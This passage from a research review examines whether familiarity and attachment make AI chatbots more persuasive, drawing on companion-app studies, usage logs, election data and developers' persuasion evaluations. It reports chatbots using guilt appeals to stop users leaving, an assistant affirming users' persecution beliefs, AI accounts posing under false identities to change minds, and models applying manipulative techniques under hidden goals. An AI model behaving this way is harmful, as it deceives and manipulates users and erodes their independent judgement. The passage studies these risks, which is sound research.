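| Argument in a typical conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| When the researchers measured views | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight afterwards |
| Effect on views | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |

Any of these differences could hide an advantage of familiarity. Velez and colleagues designed the experiment to compare covert persuasion in ordinary use with the open persuasion that most experiments study, and it does that well. It can't show what familiarity contributes, because all three groups spent the same four weeks getting to know the same assistant. People may even have transferred some of their trust in the assistant to the survey chatbot, since both came from the same research team.

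A test that the researchers ran before launch is the nearest thing to a comparison with newcomers. They recruited 1,000 people through the website Prolific, none of whom had used the experiment's platform, and gave some of them a single conversation arguing against their view of basic income. DeepSeek's model moved them by 0.56 SD and Anthropic's by 0.82 SD, both more than the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation on the voters. These results don't show that newcomers are easier to persuade, because people who take surveys on Prolific differ from voters recruited by email, and the two groups never heard the case from the same familiar source. The experiment would have needed one more group of voters, who had the open conversation with the assistant they had used all summer.

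## Evidence from companion apps and everyday assistants

The remaining evidence comes from people who chose to use a chatbot. Compared with the experiments, the interviews, surveys and usage logs cover more people, longer periods, and decisions that matter more to those making them. But researchers did not control who kept using the chatbot and who stopped.

### What long-term users report

For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 18 Replika users. Many had started out of curiosity. They confided a little, found that the chatbot didn't judge them, and confided more. This resembles the loop that Ischen and colleagues expected, in which use builds trust and trust brings people back, except that the chatbot's acceptance drove it more than useful answers did. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these users had evidence of something like benevolence but little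 evidence of ability.

Croes and Antheunis (2021) found the opposite in *Can we be friends with Mitsuku?* They had 118 people talk to Mitsuku, an older chatbot, seven times over three weeks, and the feelings that normally lead to friendship weakened over time. Mitsuku was a much poorer conversationalist than current chatbots, which may explain some of the decline. The choice of participants may explain more, because Croes and Antheunis recruited people to use a chatbot, while Skjuve and colleagues interviewed people who had chosen one and kept it. If nine in ten people lost interest in a companion app within a month, those who stayed would still describe deepening trust when interviewed.

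*Before and after lockdown*, a study that followed people in relationships with AI companions, adds that these relationships depend on the technology and its social setting as well as on the user. It found that the technology and the setting both affected whether a relationship felt authentic to the person in it.

Surveys reach people who would not volunteer for an interview about their chatbot. Silicon Canals reports on a survey, published in 2026, of 7,027 people from the United States, China, Germany and South Africa. At least one in three described some attachment-related behaviour, although the examples range from polite social language to missing the chatbot after time away. About 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets.

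That last figure is high, but telling a chatbot a secret is different from trusting its advice. People who use AI for companionship often mention privacy and freedom from judgement, which are reasons to confide in a chatbot whether or not it gives good advice. People have long written things in diaries that they would tell nobody else.

Some researchers describe the heaviest use as addiction. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, reports on an analysis of online forum posts that distinguished three types and linked them to the way chatbots grant a user's every conversational wish. Most people who post on such forums already think they have a problem, so their posts can't show how common it is. They also can't settle whether "addiction" is the right word for a habit that takes hours a day but that the person values and could stop. Even a real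 addiction would not imply much influence over a person's opinions, since people can depend on a product, as smokers do on cigarettes, without taking advice from the company that makes it.

Usage logs suggest that companionship is a small part of what people do with a general assistant. In a random sample of almost 4.5 million conversations from Claude's free and paid plans in 2025, Anthropic found that fewer than one in a thousand involved romantic or sexual role-play. It describes emotional conversations in general as a relatively small fraction of use, and notes that research on ChatGPT also found low rates. *The attachment economy is here*, from the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, claims by contrast that therapy and companionship have become the most common use of AI.

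The logs are evidence against that claim for Claude, but Claude isn't a companion app, and the logs show shares of conversations rather than shares of people. If someone has fifty conversations about work in a month and one about her divorce, 98% of her conversations would be logged as practical, even though the one about her divorce could affect her life more than the other fifty.

### Keeping users and changing their views

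Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps. The chatbots answered about four in ten with an emotional appeal, for instance by making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

The researchers then tried these appeals in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally write almost nothing after saying goodbye, so a large multiple can still be just a few messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra activity. The appeals also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

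These participants had only just started using the chatbot, so it delayed their exit without a long relationship. They may also have stayed without believing anything new. A user who writes three more messages because she is annoyed has changed her behaviour, which counts as influence, but she may now trust the chatbot less and give less weight to what it tells her next.

A sudden change to Replika showed how strongly some people are attached to a particular chatbot. In February 2023, the company that runs Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users reacted as if their companion had become someone else, and many seemed to be mourning the old one. The company later restored the feature for existing users.

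In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, a more capable model. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

The GPT-4o episode is unusually close to a choice between a more capable stranger and a familiar confidant. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a better model, GPT-5, with their accounts and saved conversations intact, and some of them demanded the weaker GPT-4o. Neither greater capability nor the ChatGPT brand won these users' loyalty to the new model. This is some evidence against the idea that a company can change the model behind a familiar name and keep all of its users' trust. Still, the protesters were the users who cared most, and some just preferred GPT-4o's writing. Their protest shows which model they wanted to talk to, but no one tested whether they would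 have followed its advice over GPT-5's.

A chatbot's ability to keep users matters indirectly, because it can't persuade someone who has left. But keeping users can also conflict with persuading them. Agreement keeps people happy, and a chatbot that always agrees loses most of its chances to change their minds.

### Users who hand over their judgement

Usage logs show more directly how people act on what an assistant tells them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, that the user was delegating moral judgements to Claude, and that the user was delegating personal decisions or actions to it.

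A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that the researchers expected to make the risks worse: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. For conversations with a moderate or severe risk, it checked for signs that the harm had happened.

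| What the model found | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their own values | 0.018% |

Risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% on health and fewer than 1% on software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, which lowered the overall rate.

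In conversations that risked leaving people with false beliefs, Claude most often agreed too readily and seldom made things up. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". Users came back with larger suspicions, and Claude endorsed those too. Claude influenced these users, since their beliefs grew, but it did so by strengthening ideas they had brought. Moving people towards a belief of the system's own would require quite different behaviour.

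The conversations about actions involve even less persuasion. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sent its words with few or no changes, and returned for the next message, sometimes for more than 100 exchanges. Claude supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Claude didn't have to argue for anything, because these users had asked it what to do. Some immediately regretted sending the messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

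Attachment to Claude and treating it as an authority were the two conditions most strongly associated with signs of actual harm. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, those signs became more common as either condition grew more severe. This is some of the best evidence from everyday use that the bond matters as well as the quality of the answers. But the same model rated both the bond and the harm from the same transcript, and a remark such as "you know better than me" could raise several ratings at once. People who tell a chatbot how they feel about it are also more likely to tell it what they did with its advice, and someone who took the advice without saying so would be counted as unharmed.

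The study can't compare the effects of relationship and capability either. To protect privacy, it looked only at single conversations, so it couldn't follow users over time. It also didn't compare how often people acted on advice from stronger and weaker models.

The low rates are also uncertain. A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, the summary that the researchers posted on LessWrong, objected that false alarms alone could produce a rate below one in a thousand. The arithmetic supports this objection. A rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 severe conversations in the sample. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce 750 false alarms, or about two-thirds of the total. When the researchers checked the model's ratings against human ones, more than 95% fell within one level, but the model could still have confused moderate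 cases with severe ones. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and people who never report their regrets don't appear at all.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to the average conversation, but tended to rate such conversations poorly when they seemed to have acted on the answers. A company that trains its models on immediate approval could therefore encourage this kind of deference without intending to. The share of rated conversations that were risky also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models, the users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

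Anthropic made the model and supplied the data, and the paper lists two of its four authors, Sharma and McCain, as working there. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, the company has since let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR run their own analyses of roughly 250,000 conversations each, and it could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse its models.

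### Delusions, self-harm and what a case can show

The most alarming evidence of influence comes from individual cases. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) lists emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm among the reported harms, alongside possible benefits such as a short-term fall in loneliness. *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms* (Dolan, 2026) describes a journal article that raises similar concerns about people with mental health problems.

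A well-documented case can show that something is possible, and a full transcript may show how it happened. Neither can show how often it happens, or what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot. Suppose one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year. Among 100 million adult chatbot users, 20,000 would have one each year even if chatbots had no effect on mental health. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot about their delusions, and some of those transcripts would look terrible. To find out whether chatbots cause additional episodes, researchers would need to compare rates among similar people who use chatbots more and less.

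The Center for Humane Technology argues that extreme cases distract from the much larger number of people who are quietly becoming dependent. That may be true, but quiet dependence would also need to be measured, and the extreme cases don't help with that. They are also poor evidence about ordinary persuasion, because a chatbot that agrees with a person in crisis night after night might still fail to sell a pension to someone who is not in crisis.

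### How often politics comes up

The logs can at least show how often an assistant has an opportunity to influence users politically. Before the US midterms in November 2026, Anthropic analysed 250,000 US conversations from one week in September. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or about 25 conversations. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) notes that 0.01% was the upper end of Anthropic's range of uncertainty.

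Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about politics. More than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But for judges, ballot measures and other contests that get little attention, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding.

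Kumkale and colleagues found that a source's credibility has the most influence on people who have no existing view and know little about the subject. A trusted source should therefore matter most in races that voters know little about. A voter who has followed the Senate race for months may ignore a chatbot's opinion of it but accept its suggestions for six judges she has never heard of.

Primaries have the same effect on a smaller scale. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data that Anthropic released, compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held them later. The primaries raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20%. The analysis defined politics more narrowly than Anthropic does, and political conversations made up about half a percent of US conversations under its definition, roughly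 the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

One reader of the analysis pointed out that people mostly ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they sought might change their vote more than the same facts would in an experiment. Information can influence a vote without any recommendation, as when a voter asks an assistant where two candidates stand on a new bus line and then picks the one who supports it.

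The figures describe opportunities that a less scrupulous company could use, rather than a campaign to influence users. Anthropic says in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it trains Claude to treat different political views with equal depth and rigour, and explicitly instructs it to stay neutral. The figures also come from one assistant, whose users may not be typical, and Free Systems acknowledges that the data don't show how many of the conversations came from the same people.

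These openings can also arise without a relationship. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, one of the researchers behind the debunking experiments, prepared for a school board election. He gave an AI an hour-long video of a candidates' forum, asked who best matched his values, and used the answer to make his choices. He needed a system that could process the video in moments, and that didn't require a relationship with it. Rand warns that AI tends to reflect users' own biases.

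### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign without its own chatbot users has to find people and persuade them to start a conversation. Chen and colleagues' framework separates receiving a message from accepting it. They estimated the cost of this outreach by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the chance that the message wins that person's support for at least a month.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
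|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Facebook's parent company, Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants from the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues discounted the video advertisement's effect but not the chatbot's. In their experiment, both had raised support by about 5 points a month later. They asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's effect would survive outside an experiment, where people don't have to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. If both methods kept the same share of their effect, whatever that share was, the chatbot would cost 48 to 74 times as much per voter as the advertisement. Someone who chooses to chat is probably paying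 more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot should keep a larger share, but that share would have to be dozens of times the advertisement's for the chatbot to be cheaper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the unequal treatment as a limitation.

The other difficulty is reaching enough people. About 8,250 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 extra votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to produce perhaps 5,500 extra votes.

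Nearly all of the $3.68 went on finding someone willing to talk, and running the model cost only about five cents. A company whose users already open its chatbot every day pays only the five cents, so with the same 5-point effect it would spend about $1 per persuaded voter. Making the model twice as persuasive, which is far more than a new version usually achieves, would cut the campaign's cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $37. On these numbers, already having users lowers the cost much more than having a better model does.

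The $1 figure depends on the regular user sitting through a whole conversation about the company's chosen subject. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, in which an everyday assistant secretly argued about basic income, the subject came up in few conversations and the campaign had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive over long use, as users come to trust them and form one-sided bonds with them, but add that such use would also be expensive. That is true for a campaign that has to pay people to keep talking, but not for a company whose subscribers pay it.

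### Influence that would be hard to see

Public opinion has not visibly shifted sharply, even though AI can move opinions by ten points in a few minutes and a large share of the public now talks to one. Simon argues that the difficulty of getting attention and changing settled views will limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future, for good uses as well as bad ones. A health service that wants people to stop smoking faces the same problem as a propagandist, since the people it most wants to reach may never start the conversation.

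Slow influence would be hard to detect. Suppose 30% of voters regularly discuss public affairs with an assistant, and over two years those conversations move a net one in fifty of them towards one party. That shifts the vote by 0.6 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would miss the change. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't help much, because they differ in age, education and other ways. If assistants from different companies leaned in different directions, their effects might also cancel out in the total even though many individual votes had changed.

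A weakness of this reply is that it could be made just as well if there were no influence. Velez and colleagues looked for a slow effect under good conditions, with random assignment and weekly surveys, and found almost none. A restrained eight-week campaign on one subject can't rule out an effect over years, but anyone who believes in a large hidden effect now has to explain why it didn't begin to show in that time.

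AI influence can more easily go unnoticed in private decisions than in elections. Election results are public and researchers have studied them for decades, but nobody counts the people who left a husband or sent a furious message to a sister because a chatbot approved. Users also raise these subjects themselves and ask what to do, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening as it did with basic income.

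A relationship may therefore increase a chatbot's influence mainly by making the user more likely to be talking to it when making a decision. The petition experiments fit this explanation, since most of the signatures came from people who already supported the cause and only needed to be asked. If this were the only effect, a bland assistant in office software would have as much influence as a beloved companion that discussed the same decisions equally often. The link between attachment and harm in the Claude conversations suggests that attachment also has an effect of its own, but it can't establish this, because the more attached users may also have asked for more advice.

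The woman who is thinking of leaving her job shows why the effects of capability and relationship are so hard to separate. On the night her boss humiliates her, she asks her old chatbot whether to resign because it is already at hand. A more capable chatbot she has never used might have given her better advice, but she doesn't ask it. If she resigns the next morning, even a complete transcript couldn't show whether she followed the advice because she trusted her old chatbot or would have followed the same advice from anything else she asked.

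## What evaluations of AI persuasion measure and leave out

Several AI companies and at least one government institute test how well new models can persuade or manipulate people. The results can affect whether a company releases a model and which safeguards it adds. Nearly all of these tests use people who have no history with the model, so they measure capability and leave out most of the influence a relationship might add.

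### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety frameworks

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track dangerous abilities in new models. The first version covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. A model would have been rated "critical" for persuasion, the highest level, if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

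OpenAI based one test on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Models wrote arguments like those on the forum, and paid contractors rated them. According to Linch, GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of the human writers. Researchers in Zurich later had GPT-4o argue on the real forum without telling users, and its accounts changed minds often enough to reach the 98th percentile. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only the second is based on changed minds. The Zurich accounts also used false identities, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. This may have given them a credibility that OpenAI's test didn't measure.

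In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It now relies instead on its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

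OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria. Influence that builds up over a long relationship fits them especially badly, because it is gradual, hard to measure and spread over many small decisions. It could still be impossible to remedy, for example if it changed the result of an election.

In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society needs to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking persuasion itself.

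OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk levels for it. It argues that monitoring a model after release may deal with manipulation better than testing the model beforehand.

Monitoring has a clear advantage for studying relationships because it observes people who have real histories with the system. But OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference, in which outsiders use a model to manipulate the public. A system designed to catch such campaigns could easily miss a regular user who gradually adopts her assistant's view of pensions. Monitoring also provides no comparison group, so it can't show what she would have believed without the assistant.

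OpenAI wrote the document partly to meet the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. For example, the Act bans subliminal techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The document suggests that OpenAI believes it can comply with the code without first testing manipulation on people, let alone on people who already know the system.

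### Google's threshold and its tests

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely. Google describes the threshold as exploratory and argues against costlier security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

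The definition refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model", which could include months of use, but the tests cover one conversation. Google recruited 610 people through Prolific for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards of common arguments. Google measured their opinions before and after, and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

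Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the flashcards on most measures but did not detectably outperform the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold. But a test of this size can easily miss a difference between models. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the difference would have had to be at least 0.19 SD, or almost 5 points on the rent-cap scale, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Google's yes-or-no outcomes generally require even more people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models usually differed by less than 5 points.

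Akbulut and colleagues extended Google's method to nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Afterwards they could commit what they believed was real money, for instance by giving up part of a £3 bonus to support a campaign group.

The model used a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies about policy when the researchers told it to use such techniques, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the more manipulative version usually changed no more minds. Counting manipulative techniques in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

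Compared with flashcards, the AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health. The health flashcards were unusually persuasive, possibly because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. If so, part of the difference between topics came from the credibility of the flashcards rather than the AI.

The studies also kept participants' history with Gemini out of the conversation. In the investment and health studies, the researchers told participants they were trying out a new platform, so even someone who used Gemini every day would have thought they were talking to an unfamiliar AI. In the policy studies, participants couldn't leave the browser window, so that they wouldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictional, but this also kept them from checking the AI's claims. On the Bayesian account, trust matters most when people can't check claims, so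 these were good conditions for testing the effect of trust, but the researchers didn't vary how much participants trusted the AI.

### Other tests

In 2024, Anthropic found that its Claude 3 model wrote arguments about as persuasive as those written by people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for things like joining a violent movement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused the most extreme requests, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Willingness matters because a model that refuses to manipulate people can't misuse their trust in that way. But a model's refusal to promote terrorism is weak evidence of whether it would push a sponsor's mortgage.

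The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, acknowledges that the effects outside such studies are uncertain. Its researchers also worked on the month-long trial of friendly and detached models. That trial is the closest to a persuasion test with users who know the system, but its results on influence have not yet been published.

None of the tests in this table used people's history with the system.

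| Test | Who took part | Contact with the AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChangeMyView test | Paid contractors | Written arguments | Ratings of the arguments |
| Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro | 610 people in Britain | One conversation | Opinions, donations, petitions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 people in three countries | One conversation of at least five exchanges | Opinions or choices, commitments, money |
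| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 people in Britain | One conversation, nine minutes on average | Opinions |

### Why persuasive ability is hard to measure

Linch argued in an October 2026 article for the research organisation Forethought that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. One reason is that, until June 2026, published studies had tested only older models, from 2024 and 2025, and most had measured only what people said they believed. Another is that practical and ethical limits keep researchers from eliciting a model's most persuasive behaviour. The studies that do measure people's behaviour involve small stakes, and Linch points out that the donations in the contest with professional canvassers were fractions of a pound.

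Linch estimates that current AI falls somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly enough to include building relationships. This is lower than the experiments suggest, because Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds that AI persuasion has strong results in studies but lacks visible effects outside them. But this gap may be due more to AI's limited reach than to a lack of skill.

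### The case for short tests

Short tests are much cheaper than long ones. If participants earn £9 an hour, a ten-minute conversation costs £1.50 per person, while ten minutes every weekday for four weeks costs £30. Companies also update their models often, and OpenAI says its evaluations have to keep up with more frequent releases. A company might replace its model before a three-month trial ends.

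Short tests also make it easier to compare models, if researchers keep the subject, format and instructions the same. Tadepalli describes a review of seven studies that found AI about as persuasive as people on average, but with results that varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. A standard ten-minute test holds the topic and format constant. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google DeepMind has published everything needed to repeat its studies, so other developers could use the same test.

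A short test can correctly rank models by their influence on long-term users without measuring how large that influence is. If a year of familiarity adds the same amount to every model's influence, or multiplies it by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. It would be wrong only if familiarity increased some models' influence much more than others', for example because one model kept its users' trust and another lost it.

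### What a single conversation leaves out

Evaluations that use a single conversation with an unfamiliar AI don't measure anything that depends on earlier conversations, including familiarity and the system's memory of what the user has told it. Memory may matter less than familiarity, since it had little effect on closeness or advice uptake in the trials lasting five days and four weeks. Nobody has properly tested how familiarity affects persuasion.

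A test with only one attempt also leaves out the effect of repetition. A chatbot that fails to sell someone a pension can try again later. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the test would measure 5%, but twenty attempts would persuade 64% of people. The real figure would be lower than 64%, because people who refuse once are more likely to refuse again, and repetition had no detectable benefit in the covert campaign about basic income.

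Current evaluations also don't test whether a model can build trust through good advice and then exploit it. They go straight to the persuasion, so the model has no track record to exploit. Developers could begin to fill this gap with fairly little work by adapting Jones and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI built up a good record before it gave a wrong answer.

Averages can hide a large effect on a few vulnerable or attached users. Suppose a chatbot could move one user in a hundred by 40 points and nobody else. The average effect would be 0.4 points, too small for an ordinary test to detect, and a group of 421 people would include only about four such users. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship, romance and mental health to future research, although users are most likely to be attached in those areas.

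The tests also can't show what people do outside a study, because participants risk a few pounds at most and know that researchers are observing them. The tests can't show how many people an AI would reach either, because the researchers assign the conversations.

Leaving trust and repetition out of an evaluation probably makes a familiar assistant look less influential than it is, while paying participants to focus on the conversation makes any chatbot look more influential. A model's influence in everyday life could therefore be higher or lower than its test result.

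### A test of both capability and familiarity

A better experiment would vary capability and familiarity separately. Researchers could give several thousand people the same everyday assistant for four weeks, with the same name, model and memory. On the last day, a chatbot would try to persuade each person, in one conversation, about a subject they had not discussed with the assistant. For each person, the researchers would randomly choose whether a strong or a weak model wrote the replies, and whether the chatbot appeared as the familiar assistant or as a new one with a different name and no memory. The chatbot's position, instructions and time limit would be the same for everyone.

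If people were assigned to groups at random on the last day, anyone who dropped out during the four weeks would leave before the groups existed, so dropouts couldn't make the groups unequal. The results would still apply only to people willing to use the assistant for a month.

The figures in this table are invented. They show how far each group's opinions might move on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with people who had a neutral conversation.

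| | Unfamiliar assistant | Familiar assistant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Strong model | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 9 | |

The main effect of capability is the difference between the two rows' averages, 10 − 5 = 5 points. The main effect of familiarity is the difference between the two columns' averages, 9 − 6 = 3 points. Both matter in this example, but capability matters more. In the woman's choice between a brilliant stranger and a mediocre confidant, the stranger is the strong, unfamiliar assistant (8 points) and the confidant is the weak, familiar one (6 points). The stranger's 2-point lead equals the difference between the two main effects.

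The interaction measures whether familiarity helps one model more than the other. Familiarity adds 4 points to the strong model's influence and 2 points to the weak one's, so the interaction is 4 − 2 = 2 points, as it would be if familiarity multiplied a model's influence by 1.5. If familiarity instead made people careless about the quality of arguments, it might raise the weak model from 4 to 10 and the strong one from 8 to 11. The interaction would then be 3 − 6 = −3 points.

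Interactions are much harder to detect than main effects. Suppose researchers divide N people equally between the four groups and measure everything in standard deviations. A main effect compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is 2/√N. An interaction compares two differences between quarters of the sample, and its standard error is 4/√N. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For effects of 0.10 SD, this gives:

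main effect: N = (2 × 2.8 / 0.10)² = 3,136

interaction: N = (4 × 2.8 / 0.10)² = 12,544

Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. If opinions have an SD of 25 points, the invented 2-point interaction is only 0.08 SD, and detecting it would take 19,600 people. A study of 3,136 people would probably find both main effects in the table but would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding the interaction. Researchers could easily conclude that trust adds to the effect of good arguments when it multiplies that effect.

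Asking people their opinions both before and after the conversation would reduce these numbers considerably. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first would cut the required sample from 12,544 people to about 4,516. A study of that size would be large but feasible, since Velez and colleagues kept 3,160 people in an eight-week experiment.

Switching models only on the last day separates capability from familiarity, but it leaves out the trust people might develop in a better model over the month. To include that trust, researchers could give some people the strong model and others the weak one from the start. The difference between the groups would reflect both better arguments in the final conversation and any extra trust from four weeks of better answers.

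### Substitutes for a year-long friendship

Four weeks of paid use can create familiarity, but most participants won't confide in the app nearly as much as the woman did over a year, and researchers can't assign people to confide in it. In a year-long study, people who disliked the app would leave, the comparison group would have to avoid similar chatbots throughout, and the company would probably change the model before the study ended.

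A partial substitute is to recruit people who already have a long relationship with a chatbot and randomly assign half to hear the case from their own companion and half from a new chatbot running on the same model. The Facebook voting experiment took a similar approach to the same problem. Giving the new chatbot a summary of the user's past conversations would help show whether any advantage came from the bond or only from what the companion knew. But the results would apply only to the kind of people who form such bonds.

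Researchers could also offer a random group of people a free year of a companion app. They couldn't make anyone use it, but they could compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, then adjust for how much the offer increased use, as Velez and colleagues did for exposure to their covert arguments. The study would need a very large sample if few people accepted.

Ethical limits affect all of these designs. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds and supplements because, as they point out, researchers can't justify causing participants real harm. Afterwards, they explained the deception in a video and a text, and participants had to pass a quiz on it. For users attached to an AI companion, the explanation itself could be harmful. Someone who has relied on a companion through a bereavement would learn that researchers had used it to manipulate her, and might lose the comfort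 it gave her.

Researchers could reduce the risk by excluding people in crisis, asking for consent in advance, and choosing requests that would do no harm if they succeeded, such as booking an overdue dental check-up. Asking for consent need not invalidate the experiment, since telling participants the AI's aim in advance made little difference in Costello and colleagues' debunking experiments. It is less clear that results from harmless requests would apply to harmful ones, because a user who books a check-up on her AI companion's advice might still refuse to lend it her savings.

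King says Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation in higher-stakes conversations, including those about deeply held beliefs. Linch considers the secret Reddit experiment more realistic because it was unethical, since real manipulators will also lie. The point about realism is fair, but such experiments are still unacceptable, and they would be worse with people who depend on a chatbot than with strangers on a debating forum.
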